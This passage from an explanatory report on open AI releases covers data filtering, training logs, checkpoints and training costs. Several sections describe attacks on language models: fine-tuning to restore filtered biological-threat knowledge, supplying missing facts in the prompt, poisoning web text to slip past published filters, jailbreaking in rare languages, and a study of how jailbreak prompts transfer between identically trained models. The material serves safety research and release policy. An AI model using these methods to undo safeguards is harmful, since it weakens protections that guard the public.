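He did this without viewing the images, which would have been illegal to collect. LAION had published a score with each link estimating how likely the image was to be sexually explicit. Thiel submitted the links with the highest scores to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's fingerprint with those of known abuse images. He then searched for similar entries, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection helped verify the results. The true number was probably higher, because many links no longer worked by then and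 fingerprint matching mostly finds images already known to the authorities.

The suspected entries made up about one in 1.8 million. Someone who checked 10,000 random entries would have had roughly a 0.6% chance of finding any. Only someone with the whole list, and LAION's scores to narrow it down, could have found them. If a company had gathered similar images privately, its training set could have contained the same material without any outsider finding out.

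The same openness meant that anyone who had downloaded the images in bulk might now have illegal files on their computer, and it gave anyone looking for abuse material a public list that included links to it. LAION withdrew the dataset the same month, but this did not affect the copies that others held.

LAION published a repaired version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. It matched its links and image fingerprints against lists from the Internet Watch Foundation, the Canadian Centre and Stanford, and removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 from Thiel's report. Many of these links were probably already dead. About 5.5 billion entries remained. People with old copies could compare them with the new version and delete the entries LAION had removed, but nothing similar exists for a model already trained on the images.

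LAION could have done this matching before it published anything, and a developer that releases image data or links today should do so. The Apertus team relied on filtering by the publishers of its image datasets, and it acknowledges that its own network filter was not a comprehensive scan for sexual or violent content. This is a weak point, because LAION had also filtered its data and still needed this matching.

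### Filtering out hazardous text before training

Removing abuse material protects the people in the images. Developers can also filter data to limit what a model knows, which matters most for open weights because users can undo trained refusals. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without the text they had filtered out as related to biological threats. Their filter used a quick keyword search first, then a trained classifier for documents that needed a closer look.

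The filtered models knew much less about the hazardous topics and did as well as the others on unrelated tasks. When the researchers tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning, the filtered models still resisted after 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. This was more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand.

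That is a strong result compared with other safeguards, but the attack needs little computing power. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the longest attack needed about 6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million, or 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. A single processor running at the 300 trillion operations per second that the Apertus team measured would finish in about half a day. An attacker would have more difficulty finding 300 million tokens of relevant text and knowing which of it is correct. A well-funded group might manage that, and the experiment didn't test an attack with ten times as much text.

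The researchers also found that someone could get round the filter without any training by giving the model the missing information in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. Filtering therefore hinders someone who relies on what the model learned in training more than someone who already has the right documents and wants help understanding them. OpenAI gave gpt-oss a web browser in its worst-case biology tests, and a developer that filters its data should test in the same way.

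Casper, O'Brien and colleagues report that the filter used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. It was less precise as a result, and threw out many harmless documents. They found mixed results in other work. Filtering seems to work when it removes a whole technical field, but less well for general tendencies such as toxicity or for narrow scientific topics. An attempt at filtering for gpt-oss was ineffective. Nobody yet knows whether a developer could filter out offensive hacking without also losing the knowledge that defenders need. Developers rarely say how much they filtered or what resources it took, so it is hard to tell why one attempt succeeded and another failed.

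### Whether to publish the filter

That gap is the best reason to publish filters. Other developers can reuse good filters, and auditors can find out what they wrongly remove. A keyword list for biological threats might delete ordinary medical text, or work in English but miss the same content in Serbian. A bug can do more damage than a bad rule. The Apertus team's program for removing test questions once deleted an entire dataset because one example was flagged, and the team noticed just before training began.

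Zingg and colleagues raise the opposite concern. People who want to corrupt a model can plant text on websites that crawlers visit, and some research indicates that those who know the filter can write text that gets past it. Zingg and colleagues find this especially worrying because filtering is one of the few safeguards that still work after a developer releases the weights.

Publishing the filter after training reduces this risk, because nobody can then use it to change the data behind that model. Attackers can only target later models whose developers use the same filter. A developer that changes its filter for each model and publishes the old one still gives auditors most of the benefit, and gives attackers less useful information. Teams that copy the published filter unchanged take on more of the risk.

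Someone could misuse a filter for hazardous text by running it over a large crawl of the web and keeping what it rejects. This would produce much of the specialist text that the attack in *Deep Ignorance* required. A list of the removed documents would make that text even easier to collect. A developer should keep the list private and think hard before releasing an accurate classifier for weapons-related text. The developer can safely publish the general method, the share of documents removed from each source and language, and the error rates. Filters for spam, duplicates or poor writing don't carry this risk, so there is little reason to withhold them.

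Open data can also help attackers choose which language to use. Language models are often easier to manipulate in languages that were rare in their training, particularly in the examples that teach them to refuse. An attacker with the data can count the examples in each language and start with the rarest. But an attacker without the data could try a dozen languages, so this is a reason to add safety examples in more languages and only a weak reason to close the data.

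### Lawsuits, privacy and the supply of open data

Most large training sets contain copyrighted text and personal details because developers collect the data from the web. If the data are open, an author can search them for a book and take the result to court, rather than having to infer from a model's answers what it was trained on. Zingg and colleagues observe that open data give claimants indisputable proof, while the law on whether such training is allowed remains unclear. A developer that discloses its use of a book is therefore easier to sue than one that used the same book without disclosing it.

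Secrecy isn't complete protection, since researchers have extracted passages of training text from closed models by prompting them. But publishing the data is riskier, and Zingg and colleagues report that legal uncertainty has reduced the amount of training data that developers publish. Some now publish most of their data and keep the rest private, partly because good proprietary text improves a model and its owners rarely agree to publication. Developers who stay fully open have to do without that text. Users of their models also face some risk, since a lawsuit could cut off access to the model or its updates, and a government that adopts an open model may attract attention to it.

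To reduce their legal exposure, the Apertus developers used no paywalled material, excluded datasets with non-commercial or share-alike licences, and removed personal information from the text. They also trained with the Goldfish loss, which leaves out a random subset of tokens when it measures the model's errors. The model is not directly trained to predict those tokens, so it is less likely to memorise a long passage. These protections are incomplete, because programs that remove personal details miss some and a model can still repeat a text word for word. Xu and colleagues do not claim that their measures are legally sufficient.

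Privacy is a harder problem than copyright because compensation doesn't make a leaked medical record private again. A developer can delete someone's details from the next version of a dataset, but not from copies people have already downloaded. However, people can often find out that their details are in a dataset only if it is open. Testing a model's behaviour to find out whether it was trained on a given record generally works poorly for large pretrained models. It works better for fine-tuned ones, so a hospital that fine-tunes a model on patient records should worry about releasing the weights, even if it never publishes the records.

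A developer can release different parts of the training data in different forms. It can publish the datasets it has the right to share, list the others with exact versions and hashes, and offer a search tool that covers the whole collection but shows only short extracts. Confidential records and ratings from people who didn't agree to publication should stay out of all three. Such a release wouldn't allow an exact replica, but it would let outsiders check for leaked test questions and look up their own work or names. It would also leave the developer open to some of the same lawsuits, because an author needs only one matching extract to sue.

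### The Apertus model that misnames its maker

Apertus 1.5 sometimes names another company as its developer, which version 1.0 didn't do. This seems like a fault that open data should explain, since the obvious cause is a training example in which another assistant introduces itself.

The developers had found such examples while preparing the data, in a multilingual dataset where some answers gave the model's name as EuroLLM, another European model. The team couldn't just delete the name, so it instructed three other models to write new answers, presenting themselves as Apertus. After the fault appeared, Xu and colleagues checked the post-training data carefully and found no text that gave another provider's identity, which rules out the obvious cause, at least in that data.

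Inspecting the training data had revealed the cause of a similar fault. The model sometimes responded to images by repeating unrelated instructions. The team looked at the captions in one of its image datasets and found pieces of the prompt given to an earlier captioning model. Inspection worked in that case because the model was copying text that appeared in the data.

The identity error could still have come from the web pages used for pretraining, which contain a lot of text by other chatbots, some of which may state their names. It could also have come from the reasoning examples that the team took from other models. Xu and colleagues cite research in which a model took on the identity of the model that wrote its training examples, even after researchers had removed every mention of that identity. If that happened here, searching the data for names would not reveal the cause. The rewritten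 multilingual answers might also have contributed, since they came from other companies' models too.

The fault could also be partly due to missing data. About 250,000 of the fine-tuning examples mention Apertus, mostly in the instructions that precede a conversation, but none are questions and answers written specifically to teach the model who made it. Adding some might fix the behaviour without revealing its cause. To find the cause, someone would have to retrain the model without each suspected source and see whether it still names the wrong company.

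## Release training code, settings, logs and checkpoints for research

To retrain Apertus 1.5 without one of its data sources, a researcher would need the data, the training code, its settings and, to avoid starting from scratch, a checkpoint from before the model was trained on that source. Solaiman lists the code, settings and training records as components for replication, but few outsiders will ever rebuild a large model. Researchers mostly use these components to find out how training produced a behaviour.

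### What each item adds to the final weights

| Item | What it contains | A question the final weights can't answer |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | The program that feeds data to the model and adjusts the weights | Does a surprising result come from the method or from a bug? |
| Settings | The learning rate, batch size, random seed and similar choices | What has to stay the same in a fair comparison? |
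| Logs | Automatic measurements such as the loss, and the engineers' notes | Did someone change the run partway through? |
| Checkpoints | Copies of the weights saved during training | When did the behaviour appear? |
| Data order | A record of which examples the model saw at each step | What had the model seen by then? |

The learning rate sets how far each adjustment moves the weights. The random seed is a number that fixes choices the program would otherwise make at random, usually the starting weights and the order of the data.

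A checkpoint's weights are enough to run the model as it was at that step. A researcher who wants to continue training as the original run did also needs the optimizer state. Adam, a common training method, keeps two running averages for every weight as its optimizer state, so including it at least triples the size of the checkpoint. A developer short of storage could publish the weights often and the optimizer state at only a few points.

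### Meta's logbook for OPT-175B

*Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of Spanish models, says that developers rarely publish complete logbooks. It cites the published logbook for OPT-175B, a model that Meta built in 2022 to approximate GPT-3, as an example. That logbook covers three months of successes, failures and bugs, according to *GPT-Free*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

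*OPT* (2022) summarises the problems Meta's researchers had training the model on 992 processors. Hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts and the replacement of over 100 machines in two months. When the loss diverged, meaning that it rose instead of falling, the engineers lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier checkpoint. The paper refers readers to the logbook for the exact details.

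The day-by-day record allows calculations that the paper's summary does not. *opt 175b*, a set of notes on the logbook, estimates that the job was running between 51.7% and 58.9% of the time. At that rate, a similar run planned on the assumption that nothing would break would have taken 1.7 to 1.9 times as long as expected.

The log also matters for research on the model's behaviour. If a behaviour changed just after the engineers lowered the learning rate, a researcher without the log might attribute the change to the data the model was training on at the time. Interruptions like Meta's also affected the training of K2, a 65-billion-parameter model. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports that hardware failed almost every week. Researchers still cite Meta's log as evidence of how often large runs go wrong, most recently in *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026).

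### Following a behaviour across checkpoints

EleutherAI made this kind of study much easier when it released the Pythia models in 2023. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Each size was trained twice, once on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and once on a copy without near-duplicates. Within each version, every model was trained on the same data in the same order, so researchers can compare small and large models without differences in training data affecting the results.

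Pythia has 154 checkpoints per model: one from before training, ten from the first 512 steps, when models change fastest, and one from every 1,000 steps after that. At two bytes per weight, the checkpoints of the largest model would fill about 3.7 terabytes. Earlier model families had far fewer checkpoints, with only two for some OPT models.

One of their studies asked when a model's accuracy starts to depend on how often it has read about something. It worked like this:

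1. They gave each checkpoint simple sums, such as 24 times 7, with the first number running from 0 to 99.
2. For each first number, they averaged the model's accuracy over all the sums that used it.
3. They counted how often that number had appeared in the text the model had read up to that checkpoint.
4. They checked whether accuracy was higher for the more frequent numbers.

They did the same with trivia questions, counting passages that mentioned all the main people or things in a question and its answer. In models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, a link between frequency and accuracy appeared after step 65,000, about 45% of the way through training. Smaller models largely never developed it.

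A researcher with only the final weights and the data could have found the link but not when it formed. The third step also depends on the data order, because a count over the whole dataset would include text that an early checkpoint hadn't been trained on yet. Pythia had only one run per model size on each version of the data, so nobody could tell from it whether a second run would have reached the same point at step 65,000 or much later.

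### What Ai2 publishes for Olmo 3

Pythia covers only pretraining, and many of the behaviours people now care about come from later stages. Ai2 has extended the approach to all of training. Its first release, described in *OLMo* (2024), included more than 500 checkpoints, the training logs and a tool for looking up which data the model was trained on at each step.

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, go further. They publish the intermediate checkpoints, the finished model from each stage, the code for training, data processing and evaluation, and training logs for both sizes, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. They also publish data for every stage:

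| Stage | Training of the 32B model | Published data |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens | The mixture used, the 9-trillion-token pool behind it, and a sample of 150 billion tokens |
| Midtraining, on more mathematics, code and questions | Two runs of 100 billion tokens, then merged | The mixture, a pool of 2 trillion tokens, and a sample of 10 billion |
| Long-context extension, on long documents | 100 billion tokens | The mixture and a pool of 640 billion tokens |
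| Post-training | Fine-tuning on examples, then on preferences, then reinforcement learning | A dataset for each step |

The mixture is the text the model trained on, which may repeat some documents. Researchers who want to test a different selection need the pool, which is the text the team chose from. The samples are for groups that can run only small experiments.

Opening every stage of training can help researchers tell whether reinforcement learning has taught a model a skill or only brought out memorised answers. Most research on reinforcement learning starts from open-weight models whose pretraining data are secret, so researchers can't check whether those data contained the test questions. Ettinger and colleagues cite research in which spurious rewards worked as well as rewards for correct answers, apparently because of such contamination. They therefore trained a set of models, called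 RL-Zero, by reinforcement learning directly from the Olmo 3 base model. They removed any overlap between the new exercises and the pretraining and midtraining data, so that gains are more likely to come from the reinforcement learning itself.

### Changing the data and retraining

A checkpoint study can show that two changes happened at the same point in training, but not that one caused the other. To test for a cause, researchers change the data and retrain the model.

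Researchers can sometimes retrain from a checkpoint instead of from the beginning. For models of four sizes, the Pythia team went back to a checkpoint 21 billion tokens before the end of training and repeated the last 7% of the run. They used the same text in the same order, but replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones. On a test of whether models link occupations with stereotyped pronouns, all four became less stereotyped, and the largest, with 6.9 billion parameters, switched from favouring the stereotype to favouring its opposite. Results on a second bias test also improved, though they were noisy.

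Biderman and colleagues explain that if they had resumed training on the same text in a different order, they couldn't have been sure that the pronouns caused the difference. The same experiment would be much less convincing on a model whose developer published the checkpoints and data but not the order.

Comparing whole training sets requires a full training run on each. For *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 versions of the training data, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. Some of the datasets come from different sources, and others differ only in how the team filtered, mixed or deduplicated the text. The team published the datasets, models and more than 30,000 checkpoints.

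Developers usually choose training data by comparing small models, on the assumption that the dataset that works best for a small model will also work best for a large one. They rarely check this, because they would have to train large models on the rejected datasets too. Magnusson and colleagues tested the assumption by training larger models on all 25 of their datasets, which gave 300 pairs to compare. Results from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better dataset for a billion-parameter model in about 80% of pairs, and were wrong on about 60. Each small model needed roughly 2% of the computing power of a large one. Eight other methods, which fitted curves to results from several model sizes, were no more accurate for the computing power they used.

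The choice of test also mattered. Very small models could identify the best data for some science questions, but for a set of yes-or-no questions, almost nothing smaller than the full-sized model helped. On two coding tests, small models got too few answers right for a useful comparison. When the team instead measured how much probability the models gave to the correct answer, the accuracy of their predictions on those tests rose to about 80%. The same change didn't help on two mathematics tests.

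Chance accounts for some of the errors. On most tests, the standard deviation between repeated runs at the largest size reached 2 percentage points for some datasets. If one dataset is truly one point better than another and both have a standard deviation of 2 points, the worse dataset would come out ahead about 36% of the time with one run on each. Averaging three runs on each would still leave it ahead about 27% of the time.

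Developers seldom publish the runs they rejected. Magnusson and colleagues note that the DCLM project released its best dataset and a model trained on it, but not the models used to choose the dataset. Small models from rejected runs take little storage, and other teams can use them to check whether the selection method was sound.

### Repeating the same recipe

DataDecide's repeated runs let researchers test whether safety results for one model apply to another model made in the same way. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used the three one-billion-parameter models trained on each of the 25 datasets. They gave every model the same safety post-training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models.

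They then collected 20 answers from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts from public test sets, and used a classifier to label refusals. For each model, they calculated how often it failed to refuse each prompt. If two models are weak against the same prompts, their rates correlate strongly across prompts.

Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of each rate, so even two copies of one model wouldn't correlate perfectly. The researchers corrected for this by comparing one half of a model's answers with the other half to estimate its reliability, ρ. For models *a* and *b*, the corrected correlation is

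*r* = *r*(observed) / √(ρ*ₐ*ρ*ᵦ*)

An observed correlation of 0.76 between two models with reliabilities of 0.95 would therefore become 0.80. The main results were:

| What the two models share | Corrected correlation | A prompt that reliably works on one also does on the other | A 10–20 point lead of one attack template over another reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
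| The same data, but different runs | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

"Reliably" here means at least nine times in ten. A new training run on the same data lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The order was the same for all 25 datasets. Of 91 attack templates, the one that worked best on one model was also the best on the other in 67% of pairs from the same run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data.

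Even fixing the seed made little difference. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with the same code, data, data order and starting weights. The original and the two repeats had an average correlation of 0.844 with one another, much closer to the 0.814 for different seeds on that dataset than to the 0.985 for a shared run. Graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order, which changes the rounding, and tiny differences can grow over a long run. So a complete release lets outsiders train a similar model, but probably not an exact copy.

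Chang and colleagues conclude that a new pretraining run may need its own red-teaming (testing by deliberate attack), even if the recipe hasn't changed. A developer that retrains its model, or an outside team that rebuilds a fully open one, should therefore check the original safety results before reusing them.

Red-teaming one training run still reveals something about another. The 10% of prompts that worked best on one model worked only about 7% less often on a model trained on the same data in a different run. Testers can reasonably start with the prompts that worked last time, but they can't assume that the worst weakness is still the worst, or that a prompt the old model refused is safe with the new one.

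The data affected how often a model failed more than which prompts it failed on. The dataset accounted for 49% of the variation in the overall failure rate, the pretraining run for 32% and the order of the post-training examples for 19%. But when the researchers compared two datasets using one model from each, they ranked the datasets in the wrong order 23.4% of the time. A developer that wants to claim its data filter makes models safer should therefore test several runs with the filter and several without.

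The study tested only models with up to a billion parameters, all from DataDecide and all post-trained with the same method, though the gap between shared and separate runs was similar at 150 million and 300 million parameters. The classifier also missed many refusals, and an audit lowered the average failure rate from 52.8% to 27.8%. Two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers by hand and still found a gap, but it was smaller and less certain.

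### The case for studying training, and the capability gap

In *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that work like this should be central to the science of AI. They complain that developers usually wait until a model is finished to patch its faults. For example, when OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", the company secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts, which made the pictures more varied but left the model as biased as before.

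They hold that studying the finished model won't fix this, because it can show what the model does without explaining why it came to do it. Training history can also correct a wrong explanation. For example, researchers once hoped to understand networks through neurons that respond to only one category. Those neurons turned out to make models perform worse, and later work explained them as leftovers from early training.

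The paper proposes three signs of progress, each harder to achieve than the last. Researchers should be able to predict a property of a model before training ends, then intervene when a run is going wrong, and finally design training that reliably produces the properties they want. Developers can already predict a model's loss from its size and computing budget, but nobody can reliably predict bias or most behaviours that matter to safety. *Deep Ignorance*, which studies filtering biological-threat text from pretraining data, comes closer to the third goal than most work, but it covers only one subject.

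Pythia shows how findings about training can improve. Its developers expected models to memorise more of the text that came late in training. Their first tests suggested that order made no difference, but other researchers later used better methods and confirmed the original expectation. Two of the six people behind *Position*, Stella Biderman and Mohammad Aflah Khan, also worked on Pythia, so they have an interest in this kind of research. However, they report that their own result didn't hold up.

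Biderman and colleagues answer four objections: that engineering works well enough without theory, that networks are too complex for a theory, that AI systems will do the research themselves, and that safety can't wait. They don't address the more practical objection that outsiders can study training only when developers publish the details. Fully open models lag behind the best ones, so findings from them may not apply to the systems that matter most.

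Xu and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that fully open models still trail open-weight ones. The gap is real, but its size depends on the skill. In the 3-billion-parameter class, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Instella* that earlier fully open models were considerably behind in mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. Ettinger and colleagues compared their strongest model, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, with Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 3 32B, which had trained on about six times as many tokens. Olmo led on seven of 16 tests and trailed on nine. It was well ahead on one test of following instructions (68.1 against 37.3) and well behind on graduate-level science questions (57.5 against 67.3).

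Those comparisons are with open-weight models of similar size. The best closed models are further ahead, by 6 to 12 months according to estimates that Casper and colleagues cited. Controlled studies need many runs, so they also use much smaller models than Olmo 3.

Whether a finding about small models also holds for frontier models depends on the property studied. In the Pythia models, the link between word frequency and accuracy was largely absent below 2.8 billion parameters, so a study of only smaller models would have missed it. A frontier model could have other properties like this that no fully open model has yet. But the differences between identically trained models appeared at all three sizes that Chang and colleagues tested, and their likely cause is not specific to small models. Researchers can make a finding more credible by testing it at several sizes and reporting whether the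 effect grows or fades as models get larger. A frontier developer could then run the same test on its own checkpoints and publish the results without releasing the checkpoints.

### What makes a pipeline release unusable

A developer can publish thousands of files and still leave out something researchers need. The most common gaps are easy to describe:

- **Missing settings.** A table of final values isn't enough if the learning rate changed during the run. The developer should publish the full schedule, the seeds and any change made by hand, with the step at which it happened.
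- **Unpinned software.** If the code installs the newest version of each library, it may stop working within months or silently use a different default. The developer should list exact versions or publish a container, which packages the whole software environment.
- **No data order.** The Pile has 334 billion tokens by Pythia's count, but the models trained on about 300 billion, so some of the text never reached them. The Pythia team tells researchers to use its data loader, the program that feeds text to the model, because counts based on the whole Pile would be wrong.
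- **A pool without the mixture.** Researchers then know what the developer could have used, but not what the model read or how often it read it.
- **Checkpoints without the optimizer state.** These are fine for observing a behaviour, but researchers can't use them to repeat the end of a run exactly as the Pythia team did.
- **Weights without reference code.** Chang and colleagues had to convert DataDecide's models to another format. They could confirm that the converted models gave the same outputs only because the original code was public.

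The developer can find most of these gaps before release by asking someone outside the team to install everything on a clean machine, load a checkpoint and train for a few hundred steps. The new loss curve should stay close to the published log, though it won't match exactly. If it doesn't stay close, or if the tester has to ask the team for a file, the release isn't ready.

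## Estimate how much a release helps others train a comparable model

The code, settings and checkpoints that let researchers study training also help others train their own models. To estimate how much, a developer has to distinguish reproducing the same model from training a different one that is just as capable.

Chang and colleagues found that exact repetition is hard even with a complete release. Scientists still want to get as close as they can, but a competitor or a criminal only needs a model that can do the job, even if it uses other data, another design or a newer training method. Withholding the training data, which Solaiman notes any exact replica needs, therefore won't necessarily stop either.

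If a model's weights are public, the training code adds little for someone planning misuse. If the weights are closed, that person can use the code only if they have enough money to train the model. Competing developers benefit from a published training pipeline whether or not the weights are public, because they want to build their own next model.

### Four costs, and what lowers each

| Cost | What it covers | What lowers it most | What a new team still pays for |
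|---|---|---|---|
| Final run | Computing for the run that produces the released model | Weights or checkpoints to continue from | All of it, if the team starts from scratch |
| Experiments and failures | Small trial models, abandoned runs, debugging | Settings, logs and trial results | Tests on its own data and hardware |
| Data work | Collecting, filtering and generating text | The datasets, then the processing code | Replacing what the developer couldn't share |
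| Know-how | People who can spot a problem and fix it | Logbooks and frank engineering reports | Hiring, or learning by doing |

### The final run of Apertus 1.0

A common rule gives the computing for a training run:

operations ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, *N* counts only those. For each token, running the model takes about two operations per parameter, and calculating the adjustments to the parameters takes about four more. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) uses the rule to put models of different sizes on one scale.

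Apertus 1.0 had 15 trillion training tokens, so the rule gives 7.2 × 10²³ operations for the 8-billion-parameter model and 6.3 × 10²⁴ for the 70-billion one. A quick estimate might assume that each graphics processor (GPU) does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour. The developers' measured speeds and current prices give higher figures:

| | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours at the assumed speed | 0.5 million | 4.4 million |
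| Cost at the assumed $2 an hour | $1 million | $9 million |
| Measured tokens per second per GPU | 6,960 | 723 |
| GPU-hours at the measured speed | 0.6 million | 5.8 million |
| Cost at $2.74 an hour | $1.6 million | $16 million |
| Cost at $3.53 an hour | $2.1 million | $20 million |

The speeds come from the developers' report on version 1.0, *Apertus* (2025). The prices are for renting NVIDIA's H100 in mid-October 2026 and come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The lower price is an index of actual transactions, and the higher is the median advertised rate. The Swiss team used a public supercomputer with a related chip, the GH200, so the results are estimates of what an outside team would pay, not what the Swiss team spent.

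The error comes mainly from assuming too high a speed. The rule itself adds little, since the Apertus team's detailed count for the larger model was 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations, only 7% more than the rule gives. At 723 tokens per second, each GPU did about 3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, or 31% of an H100's theoretical peak. Training on faster chips can also fall well short of the peak. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for NVIDIA's newer B300, but after warm-up its developers used only 21% of that, or about 4.7 × 10¹⁴.

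Even $16 million is probably too low for the 70-billion-parameter model. The team's own count of about 6 million GPU-hours leaves out failures, downtime and the time spent loading weights. The team estimates that a repeat with everything already set up would take about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, including overheads. That comes to 8.8 million GPU-hours, or $24 million at the lower price, almost three times the quick estimate.

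Publishing the training code can help a new team use its GPUs more efficiently, though the team would still have to perform all of these operations. If it reached only 15% of the peak instead of 31%, training alone would take almost 12 million GPU-hours and cost $32 million.

### Experiments usually cost more than the final run

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing and AI, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million of that went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

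The estimate is rough. It relies on press reports about documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, which included projections for the end of the year. OpenAI's accounts spread the cost of research computing over several years, and Epoch AI adjusted for this by guessing that the period was two years. Without the adjustment, the total would be $4 billion, and the share spent on final runs would rise from 9.6% to 12%. The cost of GPT-4.5, the biggest run, is even less certain. Multiplying Epoch AI's low assumptions together gives $130 million, and multiplying its high ones gives $1.2 billion. Even with the high figure, final runs would make up well under half of the total.

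Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their computing costs when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared those costs with estimates for the companies' released models:

| Company | Computing for research and development | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
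| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Suppose a team wants to train a model like the larger Apertus and divides its money as Z.ai did. It would spend $16 million on the final run and about $114 million on everything else. If a complete release let it skip three-quarters of that $114 million, its total would fall from $130 million to about $45 million. If the team divided its money as MiniMax did, the same release would cut its total from $71 million to $30 million. Three-quarters is an assumption, since nobody has measured the real fraction.

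These totals are also too high for a team that only wants to catch up. A company's research budget includes work on future models, which a follower can ignore. Followers also learn from publications and rumours, and from knowing that something works. For this reason, Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to put a larger share into final runs. MiniMax fits the prediction but Z.ai does not, and they don't think three companies are enough to test it. OpenAI's split between research and final runs may have changed since 2024, because Epoch AI reports that the company has committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026.

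Fully open projects provide more detail about individual models. Hugging Face's 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 needed over 160,000 GPU-hours for experiments and debugging, more than half as many as its final run, according to *What training a world-class LLM looks like*, a summary of the team's own account. That is a much smaller proportion than at OpenAI, perhaps because the team could start from other people's published recipes. For Apertus 1.5, Xu and colleagues logged about 2 million GPU-hours in production runs, out of 9 million allocated to the whole project. The project may not have used its full allocation, but the difference indicates how much compute the team wanted for everything besides the main runs.

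A release saves another team the most when it includes the experiments that failed. Late in the pretraining of the smaller Apertus 1.0 model, the developers switched many calculations to 8-bit numbers, which made training 26% faster. After another 300 billion tokens the loss rose sharply, so they went back to the earlier format. The failed stretch took about 9,500 GPU-hours, or $26,000 at October's transaction price. Another team can now avoid the switch, or try the modified architecture that the developers later found more stable.

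### How much know-how a document can carry

The larger Apertus run took about three months, and *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes its success as "far from guaranteed". Early on, training speed varied unpredictably, which the engineers traced partly to slow file storage and partly to a GPU driver bug. Mismatched versions of two communication programs also slowed training, and a fault in the Linux kernel crashed whole machines.

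The 1.0 report describes each of these problems and how the team responded. A group with the same type of machine could save weeks by reading it. A group with different hardware will run into different faults, so it would mainly learn what kinds of things to check. Reading about the fixes also doesn't get a team into the habit of noticing when a run is slower than it should be.

Most developers publish less than this. In Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), the SmolLM3 team complains that published reports "only show what worked" and omit the late-night debugging. A developer that wants to help others train models should therefore publish its failures. One that wants to slow rivals can withhold them without making the finished model harder to inspect, but researchers who study training would lose useful evidence.

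### GPT-2, which others rebuilt in six months

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI worried that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. OpenAI published a paper, code for generating text, and the smallest version, with 124 million parameters. It withheld the weights of the larger versions, the training code and the training text, known as WebText.

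Three larger versions followed, with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion on 5 November. During those nine months OpenAI and outside partners studied possible harms. Solaiman, who then worked at OpenAI, led its report on the staged release.

The paper explained that OpenAI had taken its text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three points. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two computer scientists from Brown University, used this description to build a substitute called OpenWebText. They adapted the public training code of another model, Grover, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with about $50,000 of cloud computing. On 22 August they released the weights, about eleven weeks before OpenAI released its own. They reported results close to OpenAI's on several standard tests.

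Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had trained a model of the same size by June. He decided not to release it after talking with OpenAI and others, and his later tests showed that it performed much worse than the original. Leahy and the Brown pair had read the same paper, so its description alone didn't guarantee a good result.

Withholding the code and data therefore delayed a public equivalent by about six months, and meant that whoever built it needed $50,000 and some skill. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That doesn't show the delay prevented misuse, because nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had released everything in February.

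Training a model comparable to GPT-2 then became much cheaper. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, reproduced the largest GPT-2 in July 2024 for $672, using eight H100s for 24 hours. In January 2026 he reported matching its average score on a set of 22 tests in about three hours on the same kind of machine, for about $73. He estimated that the original run had cost $43,000. On those figures, the cost fell almost 600-fold in seven years, or by a factor of about 2.5 each year.

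Karpathy's two runs used the same type of chip, so better data, software and training methods account for nearly all of the eightfold drop in GPU-hours. Code that repeats an old recipe doesn't shorten the final run, but a published improvement in method can make an equally capable model much cheaper to train.

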